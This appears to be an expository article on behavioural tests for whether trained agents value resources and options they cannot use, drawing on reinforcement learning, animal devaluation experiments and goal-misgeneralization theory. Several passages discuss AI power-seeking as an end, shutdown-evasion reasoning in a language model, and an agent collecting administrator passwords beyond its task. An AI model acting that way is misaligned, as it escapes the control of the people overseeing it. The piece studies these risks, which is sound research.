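# Testing trained agents for valuing unusable resources and options that can never be exercised

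## Instrumental value, cached value and wants that ignore context

Tests for valuing unusable resources and options that can never be exercised are behavioural experiments on trained artificial agents, which are programs that act step by step in an environment and have been trained to score well there. Such agents sometimes gather more money, computing power or access rights than they currently need, or avoid moves that would close off later choices. Usually they do this because it helps with the task. But training might also leave an agent drawn to resources and options whether or not they serve any task, and an observer often can't tell which explanation is right. The experimenter therefore makes the resources or options useless and checks whether the agent still pursues them. Psychologists have long done something similar with rats. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make the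 food unattractive, and see whether the rat still presses.

The method rests on a few ideas from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error.

### A key that never pays

Suppose an agent is in a room with a key on the floor and a locked chest in the corner. It can pick up the key, walk to the chest and open it. Opening the chest earns 1 point, and picking up the key or walking earns nothing. Researchers have trained agents in a maze version of this, called Keys and Chests. Points are the agent's *reward*, the number that training gives it for its actions and pushes it to increase. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, or *state*.

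A *discount factor*, γ, sets how much less a reward counts when it comes later. With γ at 0.9, a point one step later counts as 0.9, and a point two steps later as 0.81. A *value function*, V, is a learned estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow from a state. If the agent acts well, the correct values in this room are 1 for standing at the chest with the key, 0.9 for having just picked up the key, and 0.81 for standing empty-handed beside the key.

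The agent starts without these numbers and gets to them by correcting itself. After each step it computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward for the step, s the state it left and s′ the state it reached. This δ is the *temporal-difference error*, a measure, as the tutorial *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026) puts it, of how surprising the outcome is. The agent then moves V(s) by some fraction of δ. With a fraction of one half, and all estimates starting at zero, the numbers run like this:

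| After run | Empty-handed, beside the key | Just picked up the key | At the chest with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| many | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The one-point reward from the chest spreads backwards through the agent's value estimates, one state per run. Eventually the agent values holding the key at 0.9, even though the key itself has never given any reward.

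Many agents have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates value. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes this split as the basis of many modern algorithms. Both parts learn from the same δ. On the third run, the agent gets a reward of 0 for picking up the key, but δ for that step is 0.9 × 0.225 − 0, or about 0.2. Because δ is positive, training directly reinforces picking up the key at that step, based on the critic's estimate, and the actor becomes more likely to do it next time.

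### Looking it up and working it out

The 0.9 is a *cached value*, a stored estimate of how good something is that the agent uses without working out again what the thing leads to. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards*, a modelling study of learning systems in the brain, describes this kind of store as recording which action promises the higher payoff but not the state that action leads to. On this account, the 0.9 contains no information about a chest.

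A planner instead calculates the key's value each time it has to choose, using a model of the room (the key opens the chest, and the chest gives a reward of 1). As long as nothing changes, the planner also arrives at 0.9, and the two agents take the same path.

Now suppose someone empties the chest. Once the planner's model includes that fact, the key's value drops to 0. The agent with stored values still has 0.9 for the key, even after its first trip to the empty chest, because the missing reward lowers only the chest's estimate, from 1 to 0.5. The key's estimate starts to fall on the second trip, to about 0.68. *Predictive representations* (2024) covers a case in which the learner never revisits the start of a path after the payoffs at its end have changed. A learner that relies purely on stored values then goes on preferring the old start. Relying on stored values does avoid a search,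 which *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* notes can take a lot of computation.

Real agents can combine planning with cached values. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) discusses using a planner's imagined runs to train cached values. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes planners that search only a few steps ahead and use cached values where the search stops. If the chest lies beyond that point, the planner also depends on a cached value for the key.

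A neural network computes V from the whole scene rather than looking up a stored value for "key", so it could give 0.9 to a key near a chest and 0 to a key in a bare room. Whether it does depends on the rooms it was trained on and, if all of them had a chest, on how it generalizes to a room without one. A cached value can therefore take context into account, but it isn't guaranteed to.

### Useful here, or wanted everywhere

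*Instrumental value* is the value a thing has because of what an agent can get with it. The key has high instrumental value in a room with a full chest and none in a room with no chest. Philosophers contrast instrumental value with final goals, which an agent values for their own sakes. Some means are useful for almost any final goal, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom called these convergent instrumental goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) lists the usual candidates, including self-preservation, resources, information and keeping one's options open, and suggests that many if not all of them are forms of power.

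A *context-free want* is a disposition to give up something else to get a thing across situations, including those in which the thing has no use. An agent with such a want for keys would give up a tenth of a point for a key in a room with no chest, in a room where the chest is open and empty, and on the last step of a run, when it has no time left to walk anywhere.

A want that ignores context is defined across situations, so no single situation can establish it. An agent that takes one useless key may be acting on an outdated cached value of 0.9, which a few more trips would lower, or it may have mistaken a crate for a chest. In either case, the agent stops taking useless keys under some variations of the room. An agent whose want ignores context keeps taking them across those variations. Such wants come in degrees, since one agent may give up something for useless keys in more kinds of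 room than another, or give up more.

A want that ignores context must also be a disposition rather than a lack of ability. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) draws this distinction for machines that other researchers have described as anxious or addicted. An ability is what the machine can do when the situation calls for it, and a disposition is what it does with its abilities intact. An agent that cannot recognize a room without a chest lacks an ability, but one that can recognize it and still pays for the key is showing a disposition.

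A learned reward function can also treat a means as an end, which is a different problem from cached value. Developers often train a reward function on people's choices between samples of behaviour, and those choices partly reflect what people expect to happen next. Someone who prefers the clip in which the agent holds the key may care only about the chest. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse how badly an agent can perform as a result, using a world with three states: a waiting state with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward −1, and a goal that gives a large reward and sends the agent back to the waiting state.

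Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 and the agent has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the waiting state. The full circuit then earns an average of about 0.97 per step. If the learned reward function wrongly assigns 5 to the stepping stone, staying there forever earns 5 per step under that function, compared with about 1.03 for the circuit. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. Marklund and colleagues give a real example from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. An agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on a learned reward function in 2018 climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

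An agent rewarded for keys themselves makes no mistake, by its own reward, in valuing a useless key, and further experience won't lower its estimate of the key's value. If the agent was never rewarded for keys themselves, encountering enough useless ones should lower its estimate, as long as it keeps learning.

### Turner's argument for power-seeking as an end

Could training by itself, with a reward that pays only for finished tasks, produce a context-free want for power? Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who posts on the Alignment Forum as TurnTrout, thinks that it might. His argument runs:

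1. People will set up AI systems to work on their own and get tasks done reliably.
2. Doing so will reinforce whatever behaviour gets tasks done reliably, and that behaviour will generalize.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
4. The AI will complete those tasks by seeking power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce its power-seeking over and over.
6. There is a decent chance that the circuits strengthened in this way put gaining power first for the AI's own sake, and not only for the user's.

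He therefore concludes that there is a decent chance the AI seeks power for itself when it can. In the room with the chest, the corresponding worry is that an agent that has grabbed ten thousand useful keys will have learned to grab keys even when they are useless.

In earlier work, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved that optimal policies tend to seek power in environments with certain symmetries. The theorem covers only policies that are already optimal, and power has only instrumental value in it. The six premises concern what training produces in an actual network, which may be far from optimal. They are an argument, not an experimental result, and the "decent chance" in them has no number attached.

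The best reason to doubt the conclusion is in the last step. "Gather power when the task needs it" and "gather power" earn the same reward as long as every training task needs power, so reinforcement strengthens both alike. But gathering power usually uses up something, if only time. Once the training mix includes tasks where it doesn't help, the conditional rule scores better, so training pushes towards it. An agent trained on a wide range of tasks would presumably meet many of those. We can't infer from the premises how many it takes, or whether the network learns the condition in general or only for the cases it has seen, and I don't think anyone can settle that by reasoning alone.

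The available evidence bears only loosely on the argument. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 prompts to an open language model with 7 billion parameters at each stage of its training. The prompts probe for reasoning about topics such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour, and another model judged the answers. It flagged 25.0% of them before reinforcement learning began, 46.1% near an early peak, and 11.8% at the end. So this behaviour does not simply increase with more reinforcement learning. The judge is not very reliable, though, since a second judge agreed with it on only 55% of answers at the peak. The training also rewarded answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and code, where gaining power would rarely help. Alparslan and colleagues add that a flagged answer does not show that the model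 has an internal goal or that the behaviour would persist in other contexts.

In a comment on Turner's post, gwern doubts that there is a separate phenomenon here. He argues that an agent that handles all sorts of tasks for all sorts of users benefits from keeping some savings and buying a little spare computing power, even when it can't name a purpose for them. Like insurance, these precautions usually go unused. He also argues that any agent must at some level stop deliberating and act, so we can't conclude anything about the whole agent from a part that simply seeks power. This is a good objection to treating ordinary thrift as a context-free want. It weakens when the agent can know that its savings will have no later use, because then they insure against nothing.

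### Taking the use away

One way to build such a situation is an *unusable-resource test*, which offers the agent a resource that it can't use and must give something up to get. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes a similar but simpler test, a grid world with a key but no door.

A *task-removal test* starts with an option that was worth keeping, such as access to a storeroom the agent needed for its tasks. The experimenter removes those tasks, lets the agent keep the option only by giving something up, and records whether the agent still does so.

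Whether an agent wants a resource only because it is useful for a task affects how people can control the agent. Suppose a company uses an agent to move its databases, and the agent collects administrator passwords along the way. If it collects them only for the move, the company can control the collecting by controlling the job, because a narrow job gives the agent little reason to start and the reason ends with the move. If the agent wants access regardless, a narrow job won't stop it, and the company has to limit the access itself or change the training. An agent that wants access only for a task can still do harm during the task, since a task that requires more power gives it a strong reason to acquire that power.

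## How devaluation experiments work in animals

A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever triggers the press, whatever the rat expects. Its behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the food keeps coming. Psychologists distinguish the two by making the food worthless to the rat after training, a method called *devaluation*. They call an action *goal-directed* if the animal performs it because it knows what the action leads to and currently values that result, and a *habit* if the animal performs it whether or not it values the result.

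### Spoiling the food away from the lever

The rat first learns that pressing a lever brings food. The researchers then either give it the same food for free, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick, or let it eat until it wants no more. Finally, they give it the lever again and count its presses, but deliver no food. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, for example, rats received 40 free deliveries on each of three days, with an injection straight after each session, and took a ten-minute test a day later.

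The rat must not be pressing the lever when it falls ill. Otherwise it might come to avoid the lever itself, and a drop in pressing would not show that it values the food less. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) describes the procedure as a small decision problem, much like the room with the key and the chest. Pressing the lever and then going to the food tray earns 1 before the poisoning and −1 after it. A planner that knows both steps will stop pressing without trying the lever again.

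An injection that makes a rat sick might also leave it sluggish or wary of the box, and either would reduce its pressing. Researchers therefore need a control group that gets the same treatment with an outcome the lever doesn't produce. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) had hungry rats press a lever for one food and gave them a second food regardless of what they did. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated strictly within each session. The researchers then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and the control group an aversion to the free food. In both experiments, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less in the test. Both groups had been sick and had come to dislike a food, and they differed only in whether the lever had produced that food, so the rats must have learned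 that pressing led to that particular food.

Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes a simpler control, in which rats get the same food and the same drug but on separate days. When researchers use satiety instead of illness, they compare animals that have filled up on the food the lever earns with animals that have filled up on a different food, so that both groups are full.

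### Why no food arrives during the test

Suppose a rat relies only on cached values and has a stored value of 1 for pressing a lever, but the food is now worth −1 to it. If the researchers delivered food in the test and the rat moved its estimate halfway towards each new result, one press would lower the estimate from 1 to 0, and another would lower it to −0.5. The rat would soon stop, even if it had never known what the lever produced. A *test without feedback* removes this chance to learn, so if the rat presses less than the controls, the difference has to come from what it already knew.

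Withholding the food teaches the rat that the lever no longer delivers it. The same rat's estimate would fall from 1 to 0.5 after one unrewarded press and to 0.25 after the next. The control rats learn this at the same rate, so researchers look at the difference between the groups, not at whether pressing declines, and they keep the test short.

Experimenters also have to check that the animal really rejects the food, often by delivering it again after the test. In *Stimulus control of habits*, while no pellets came, rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed about as much as rats that had received a harmless salt injection. Once pellets came again, the rats with the aversion pressed less. So the aversion was real, and the rats had pressed in the earlier test without taking it into account.

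How much the animals eat can also show whether the treatment worked. The rats with the aversion to sucrose had already eaten fewer pellets than the others during the treatment. In *Reward-Related Behavioral Paradigms for Addiction Research in the Mouse*, mice that had been made sick ate fewer pellets than other mice on the second day of the treatment, yet pressed the lever just as often in the test. Another reason Adams and Dickinson put the food back was to find out whether the control group's aversion to the free food was as strong as the other group's aversion to the earned food. The two were comparable. If the control group's aversion had been weaker, those rats might have pressed more only because the treatment had worked less well on them.

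### How longer training changes the result

In 1982 Adams found that the outcome of the test depends on how much training comes before it. According to Keramati and colleagues' summary, rats press less for a devalued food after moderate training but keep pressing after extended training. Later studies repeated this finding. The usual explanation is that repetition gradually shifts control from a goal-directed system to a habit system. Bouton estimates that about 360 rewarded presses can create a habit when a rat can press freely for long stretches.

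The number of rewarded presses on its own poorly predicts whether a habit will form. Bouton and his colleagues trained rats to press only while a 30-second tone was playing. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less once they had an aversion to the food. Only about half of the tones had brought any food. When the researchers made every tone bring food and matched the total number of rewarded presses, the rats did form a habit. Bouton suggests that habits form when the reward becomes predictable and animals pay less attention to their actions. Rescorla and Colwill (1985), in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, had already reported a case in which rats did not become indifferent to the food after long training.

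### Finding out that the food has changed

A rat can also keep pressing because it hasn't yet found out that it dislikes the food. Falling ill after a meal often isn't enough to teach it this. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in one session and then received one injection that made them ill. Only the rats that tasted the sugar again before the test pressed less. They propose that the illness creates a hidden link between the sugar and feeling sick, and that the rat learns what the sugar is now worth to it only when it tastes the sugar again and finds it unpleasant. They call this *incentive learning*.

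Rescorla got a different result when he trained rats on a lever and a chain, one earning pellets and the other sugar, and made them sick once after they ate one of these rewards. Before tasting that reward again, the rats cut back on the action that had earned it. Balleine and colleagues noticed that in their own earlier experiments the rats had to push open a panel to reach the reward after pressing the lever, while Rescorla's rats didn't. Perhaps devaluation immediately affects the action just before the reward, but affects earlier actions only after the animal has experienced the devalued reward.

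Researchers trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session with sugar as the reward, they gave eight rats an injection that made them sick. The other eight got the injection six hours later, a delay that had left the sugar's appeal intact in earlier experiments. The next day, in a test without sugar, the rats injected immediately performed the last action less often than the others, but the earlier action just as often. In a further experiment, all the rats became sick straight after the sugar, and half of them tasted it again before the test. Those rats performed the earlier action less often than the rest, but the last action just as often.

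This matters for resources because an agent gathers a resource some steps before it benefits from it. If the researchers had measured only the earlier action, they might have concluded that the rats were acting out of habit, even though the rats had already cut back on the action closest to the sugar.

### Five failures to produce habits in people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that people form habits through long training much as rats do. Their participants pressed keys for snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for that snack than those who had trained for one. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) tried five times to produce such an effect with longer training and failed each time.

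In two of their experiments, people pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks or loud noises, and the researchers then disconnected one electrode or removed one earpiece. In another, people earned several kinds of coin, and the researchers announced that some had become worthless. The other two followed the snack procedure of Tricomi and colleagues as closely as possible, one in New York and one in Amsterdam.

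| Task | People | Amount of training compared | Bayes factor against an effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | 1.8 |
| Avoiding loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | 0.7 |
| Earning coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue | 4.0 |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | about 1,900 or 8,600 presses | 4.0 |
| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | about 2,100 or 11,400 presses | 3.7 |

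The Bayes factor in the last column is how many times better the results fit a model in which longer training makes no difference to devaluation than a model in which it does. A value of 4 is moderate evidence that longer training made no difference. The 0.7 for loud noises is slight evidence that it did, but the people with the most training in that experiment were, if anything, more responsive to devaluation than the middle group.

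The devaluation worked in both the shock and snack experiments. In the shock experiment, people cut their responses by 74% on the side that could no longer shock them and by 2% on the other side. In the snack experiments, after filling up on one snack, people said they wanted it less than the other. They still pressed for it to some extent, but no more after long training than after short training.

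de Wit and colleagues are careful about what follows from this. More training might have worked, and so might a simpler task, since rats that have a choice between two actions during training also stay goal-directed. A later study did succeed. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, people trained on a game-like phone app, and those who trained for longer responded less to devaluation. Even there, the most engaged users, who had received more training and more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, still describe the shift from action to habit as hard to reproduce in people. As their title indicates, they did no better with a different test, in which responding prevents the reward.

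### What stopping and continuing show

Stopping is much more informative than continuing. If a rat presses less than the controls for a devalued food, and gets no food during the test that could teach it anything new, it must have connected the lever with that food and taken the food's current value into account. It may still not plan step by step. An agent could stop just as promptly by storing which states tend to follow from which, as with the successor representation that *Predictive representations* describes, and combining this with the current values of those states.

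A rat that keeps responding for food after devaluation may be acting out of habit, but it may also still like the food, or not have tasted it since the illness. A human participant who continues may have misunderstood the task, as 6 of the 43 people in the coin experiment apparently did. Devaluation can also change some of an animal's behaviours and not others. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, mice that had trained for a long time kept pressing a lever after devaluation, but they licked less and checked the food tray less. Lever presses alone would not have shown that the mice had registered the change.

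In a devaluation test, researchers define habit and goal-directed control as opposites, so a person who keeps responding may have an unusually strong habit or unusually weak control over an ordinary one. De Wit and colleagues regard this as another central problem in the study of habits. In an earlier experiment, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept avoiding a shock that could no longer come more than other participants did, but only after long training. They may form habits more easily, or the other participants may have formed the same habits and overridden them. A finding from another task supports the second explanation. Patients who did badly in the devaluation test tended to know less about which action led to which outcome, but their performance was unrelated to how well they knew which cue called for which action.

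### Habits with and without values

Researchers disagree about what a habit is. Many computational models treat it as a cached value. On this account, the rat presses because its stored estimate of the value of pressing is still high. *Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) returned to an older idea, that a stimulus triggers the action directly, without the animal estimating the action's value. In its model of *value-free habits*, taking an action strengthens the habit of taking it, whatever the outcome.

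A simple rule of this sort would move the strength of a habit a tenth of the way towards 1 each time the rat presses, and a tenth of the way towards 0 each time it does something else. Starting from 0, the strength after 20 presses in a row is about 0.88, whether or not the presses brought food.

The rat needs a reason to start pressing, and in the model a separate goal-directed system provides it. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues simulate such an agent in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*. One action is rewarded half the time and another never is, and after 1,000 trials the two swap. The goal-directed system soon learns that the other action is now better. The habit system keeps favouring the old action until the agent has consistently chosen the new one for some time. The agent chooses by a weighted mix of the two systems, and the weight on the goal-directed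 system gradually falls as the habit grows.

*Habits without values* shows that this model reproduces the main findings about habits, including insensitivity to devaluation. It also explains why animals and people in choice experiments tend to repeat their last choice regardless of how it turned out. But a cached value also stays unchanged after devaluation, so a test without feedback can't distinguish the two accounts. Delivering the spoiled food can, because a cached value falls with each bad experience, while a value-free habit strengthens with every press, however bad the food, and weakens only once something else has made the rat stop.

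The human evidence supports separating habits from cached values, but only indirectly. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies that measured how much people rely on a model of the task and how much on cached values. People who relied more on a model adjusted better after devaluation, but reliance on cached values was unrelated to how well they adjusted. In the phone-app study, people who relied more on cached values were more likely to be goal-directed, the opposite of what the cached-value account predicts. These are correlations between tasks, and most tasks of this kind produce few habits in people, so the results fit the value-free model but do not show that it is correct.

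### From the lever to the key

Psychologists want to know what drives a rat's action, whereas the question for trained agents is whether they have come to want something they gather along the way for its own sake. To apply the animal procedure unchanged to the room with the key and the chest, an experimenter would empty the chest, let the agent find out without giving it a chance to pick up the key, stop all learning, and then watch whether it still picked up the key.

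If an agent kept collecting keys after they became useless, a psychologist would call this a habit. That label would cover an agent that grabs any key by reflex, an agent with an outdated cached value of 0.9 for keys, and an agent whose goal is to get keys. The third agent is goal-directed, so it doesn't behave like a habitual rat. It would take an unfamiliar route to a key or use a new action to get one, while a reflex that depends on a familiar cue would probably not carry over to these situations. To tell these agents apart, an experimenter has to offer the key in ways that didn't occur in training.

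Illness also makes the food harmful, which gives the rat a reason to stop pressing the lever. A key in a room without a chest is useless but harmless, so an agent may pick it up without valuing it if it loses nothing by doing so. An unusable-resource test therefore makes the agent give something up to get the key.

Finally, the lithium chloride devalues the food the rat was working for. To test whether an agent wants keys, the experimenter instead has to leave the keys unchanged and make them useless. The closest animal experiments use tokens that the animal can no longer exchange for food.

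## Why ordinary behaviour does not separate wanting from using

In normal work, a key is useful almost every time the agent finds one. An agent that wants keys for their own sake will then do the same things as an agent that wants them only for opening chests. Watching an agent at its normal work is easier than making a key useless, but it doesn't show which kind of agent it is.

### A corridor with a detour

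Suppose an agent can reach an exit by a direct route that takes 5 steps, or by a 7-step route on which it picks up a key on step 3. Reaching the exit earns 1 point and ends the run. In training, a locked chest stands one step before the exit on both routes. Opening it requires the key and earns another point. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point earned on step 5 counts as 0.9⁵, or 0.590.

| | Direct route | Route past the key |
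|---|---|---|
| Chest before the exit | 0.9⁵ = 0.590 | 0.9⁶ + 0.9⁷ = 1.010 |
| No chest | 0.9⁵ = 0.590 | 0.9⁷ = 0.478 |

In training, the detour is better by 0.419, so an agent that cares only about points takes it. Suppose another agent also likes keys, so that picking one up is immediately worth an extra *w* points to it. The key comes on step 3, so the liking adds 0.9³ × *w*, or 0.729*w*, to the value of the detour. This agent takes the detour too, and so does an agent that dislikes keys, as long as the dislike is smaller than about 0.575. Watching ten thousand of these runs would therefore show only that *w* is greater than about −0.575.

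Without the chest, the detour lowers the return by 0.590 − 0.478 = 0.112 and gains nothing except the key. The agent takes it only if 0.729*w* is more than 0.112, so *w* must be more than about 0.154. A single choice here rules out more values of *w* than all the runs with the chest did. It still can't distinguish an agent with a liking of 0.1 from one with no liking, since both go straight to the exit.

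### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the general problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour, assuming it acts optimally. Usually many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides this ambiguity into two sources.

*Representational* ambiguity exists between reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in every environment. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by ten, or adding the same amount to the reward of every state, gives the agent no reason to act differently. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars. They also include the special case of an agent whose reward is the same everywhere. Anything that agent does is optimal, so no experiment can rule out a constant reward.

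*Experimental* ambiguity exists between reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in those the observer has watched. The liking for keys in the corridor with a chest is ambiguous in this way. Amin and Singh give the example of a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. The agent may be rewarded only at x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y and go through y whenever a shortest path to x passes through it. Moving the walls shows which is true. In one rearranged maze the agent's behaviour shows that it likes y, and in another it goes to y rather than x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

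They also measured how accurately an agent's rewards can be inferred from its behaviour in a single environment. They simulated agents on a grid of 100 squares, of which one gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave 0. They then tried to infer these rewards from an agent's complete policy in one maze, repeating the attempt with 100 randomly generated mazes and various settings of a standard inference method. Even the best attempt misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5 points.

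An observer who can change the environment freely can learn much more about what an agent values. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the agent's best and worst states by offering it choices between pairs of states. For each remaining state, it then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability *p* and otherwise to the best. If the agent switches from gambling to staying when *p* passes 0.7, the state is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The observer can test all these states at once, and each round of tests halves the uncertainty about their values. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough.

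So representational ambiguity always remains, but it does not affect what the agent does. An observer can reduce experimental ambiguity by choosing good environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) builds on the same idea by having the observer infer rewards from several tasks to predict behaviour in new ones.

These guarantees assume that the agent sees the whole environment, acts optimally for its goal, and carries that goal into new environments without error, and that the observer can design those environments. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* argues that these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. A neural network trained only in corridors with chests may behave oddly in a corridor without them, so its choice there needn't reflect a stable preference.

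### Levels that tell two goals apart

Training an agent leaves the same ambiguity as watching one. If some feature of the environment accompanies the reward throughout training, the agent may learn to pursue that feature instead. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs past obstacles to a coin, and always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they then placed the coin at random, the agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. This is called *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

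Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the situations that can separate two such goals. They call each possible situation a *level*, written θ. A corridor with a chest is one level and a corridor without a chest is another. Let R be the intended goal, R̃ a stand-in for it, and V_R(π; θ) the discounted reward that a policy π can expect in level θ under R. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the stand-in is also optimal for the intended goal:

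argmax_π V_R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V_R(π; θ)

A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the stand-in falls more than C short of the best possible result under the intended goal. That is, some π in argmax_π V_R̃(π; θ) has

V_R(π; θ) < max_π′ V_R(π′; θ) − C

In the corridor, let R reward chests and exits, and let R̃ reward the same things plus 0.2 for a key. If there is a chest, the only optimal policy under either goal takes the detour, so the level is non-distinguishing. If there is no chest, the optimal policy for R̃ still takes the detour, and its return under R is 0.112 below the maximum. The level is therefore C-distinguishing for any C below 0.112. If R̃ gives only 0.1 for a key, its optimal policy goes straight to the exit, and the corridor without a chest no longer distinguishes the goals. Whether a level can reveal a preference therefore depends on the strength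 of the preference as well as the design of the level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels *possibly* distinguishing because the definition requires only one policy that goes wrong. Suppose R̃ rewards only collecting keys. Once the agent has the key, walking to the exit and wandering are equally good under R̃, so an agent with this goal may or may not lose true reward. Training in such a level discourages only the agents that wander.

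### When distinguishing levels are rare

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use these definitions to prove that ordinary training can fail to correct a wrong goal. Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their larger share once the agent is in use. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The theorem assumes discounted returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It allows for imperfect training, which finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best.

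Their Theorem 1 is that if α ≤ ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average in training, is optimal for the stand-in goal in use, and falls more than βC short of the best average under the intended goal in use.

The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the stand-in goal everywhere and, in each C-distinguishing level, does so in a way that loses more than C. In the non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing, by definition. In the others it loses at most 1 each, because returns lie between 0 and 1. The average loss in training is therefore at most α, and so at most ε. In use, the policy loses more than C in a share β of the levels. If α and ε are both 0.01, β is 0.9 and C is 0.5, an agent can be near-optimal in training and then lose more than 0.45 on average in use.

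The condition α ≤ ε covers the worst case, in which a wrong choice loses a whole point. In the corridor a wrong choice loses only 0.112, so a liking for the key can survive training more easily. An agent that always took the key would still score within 0.01 of the best average if nearly 9% of the corridors had no chest.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but whether training produces it depends on what is easy for the network to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in mazes where a mouse looks for cheese. In one set, most training mazes had the cheese in the top-left corner. Agents trained on a fixed mixture of mazes kept going to the corner unless about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was similar in the Keys and Chests maze. In another set, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and separating the two in 1% of the mazes was enough. In CoinRun, Langosco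 and colleagues found a large improvement when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

These figures bear on Turner's argument, which depends on how many of the training tasks offer no use for power. In small mazes, the share of distinguishing levels required varied about tenfold between environments that look much alike. These experiments don't provide a comparable figure for the tasks on which companies train large agents.

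A training method can also find the informative levels by measuring *regret*, which is how far a policy's return in a level falls short of the best possible return there. An agent that values keys at 0.2 has a regret of 0 in the corridor with a chest and 0.112 in the corridor without one, so a procedure that keeps choosing high-regret levels will keep returning to the corridor without one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum loses at most ε on any mixture of the levels considered. In the mazes with cheese in the corner, their regret-based methods succeeded with 1% of distinguishing levels, while ordinary training needed about 10%. When no distinguishing levels occurred in training, only a version that could edit levels into distinguishing ones avoided the problem, because methods that only replay levels had none to replay.

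### Measuring the price

The corridor without a chest gives a yes-or-no answer: the agent either likes keys at more than 0.154 or it doesn't. The experimenter can get a number by keeping the key on step 3 and lengthening the way from the key to the exit. If the detour adds *d* steps, the agent takes it when

0.729*w* > 0.9⁵ − 0.9⁵⁺ᵈ

and dividing by 0.729 gives *w* > 0.81 × (1 − 0.9ᵈ).

| Extra steps | Smallest liking that makes the detour worthwhile |
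|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.154 |
| 4 | 0.279 |
| 6 | 0.380 |
| 8 | 0.461 |
| 10 | 0.528 |

An agent that takes the key for 4 extra steps and refuses it for 6 has a liking between 0.279 and 0.380. To narrow this down, the experimenter can put the exit 4 steps away by the direct route and keep the detour at 4 extra steps, which gives a threshold of 0.310. If the agent refuses the key, its liking is between 0.279 and 0.310. Amin and Singh's gambles work the same way. Changing distances is usually more practical than changing the points at the exit, because an agent whose weights stay fixed during the test acts on the exit value it has already learned.

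The top row of the table describes a key on a route that is no longer than the alternative, so an agent may take the key just to break a tie. Lengthening the way out can measure a liking only up to 0.81. An agent with a stronger liking takes the key however long the way out becomes, because the key alone is worth more to it than the 0.590 it would get by going straight to the exit. To measure a stronger liking, the experimenter has to bring the exit closer or delay the key.

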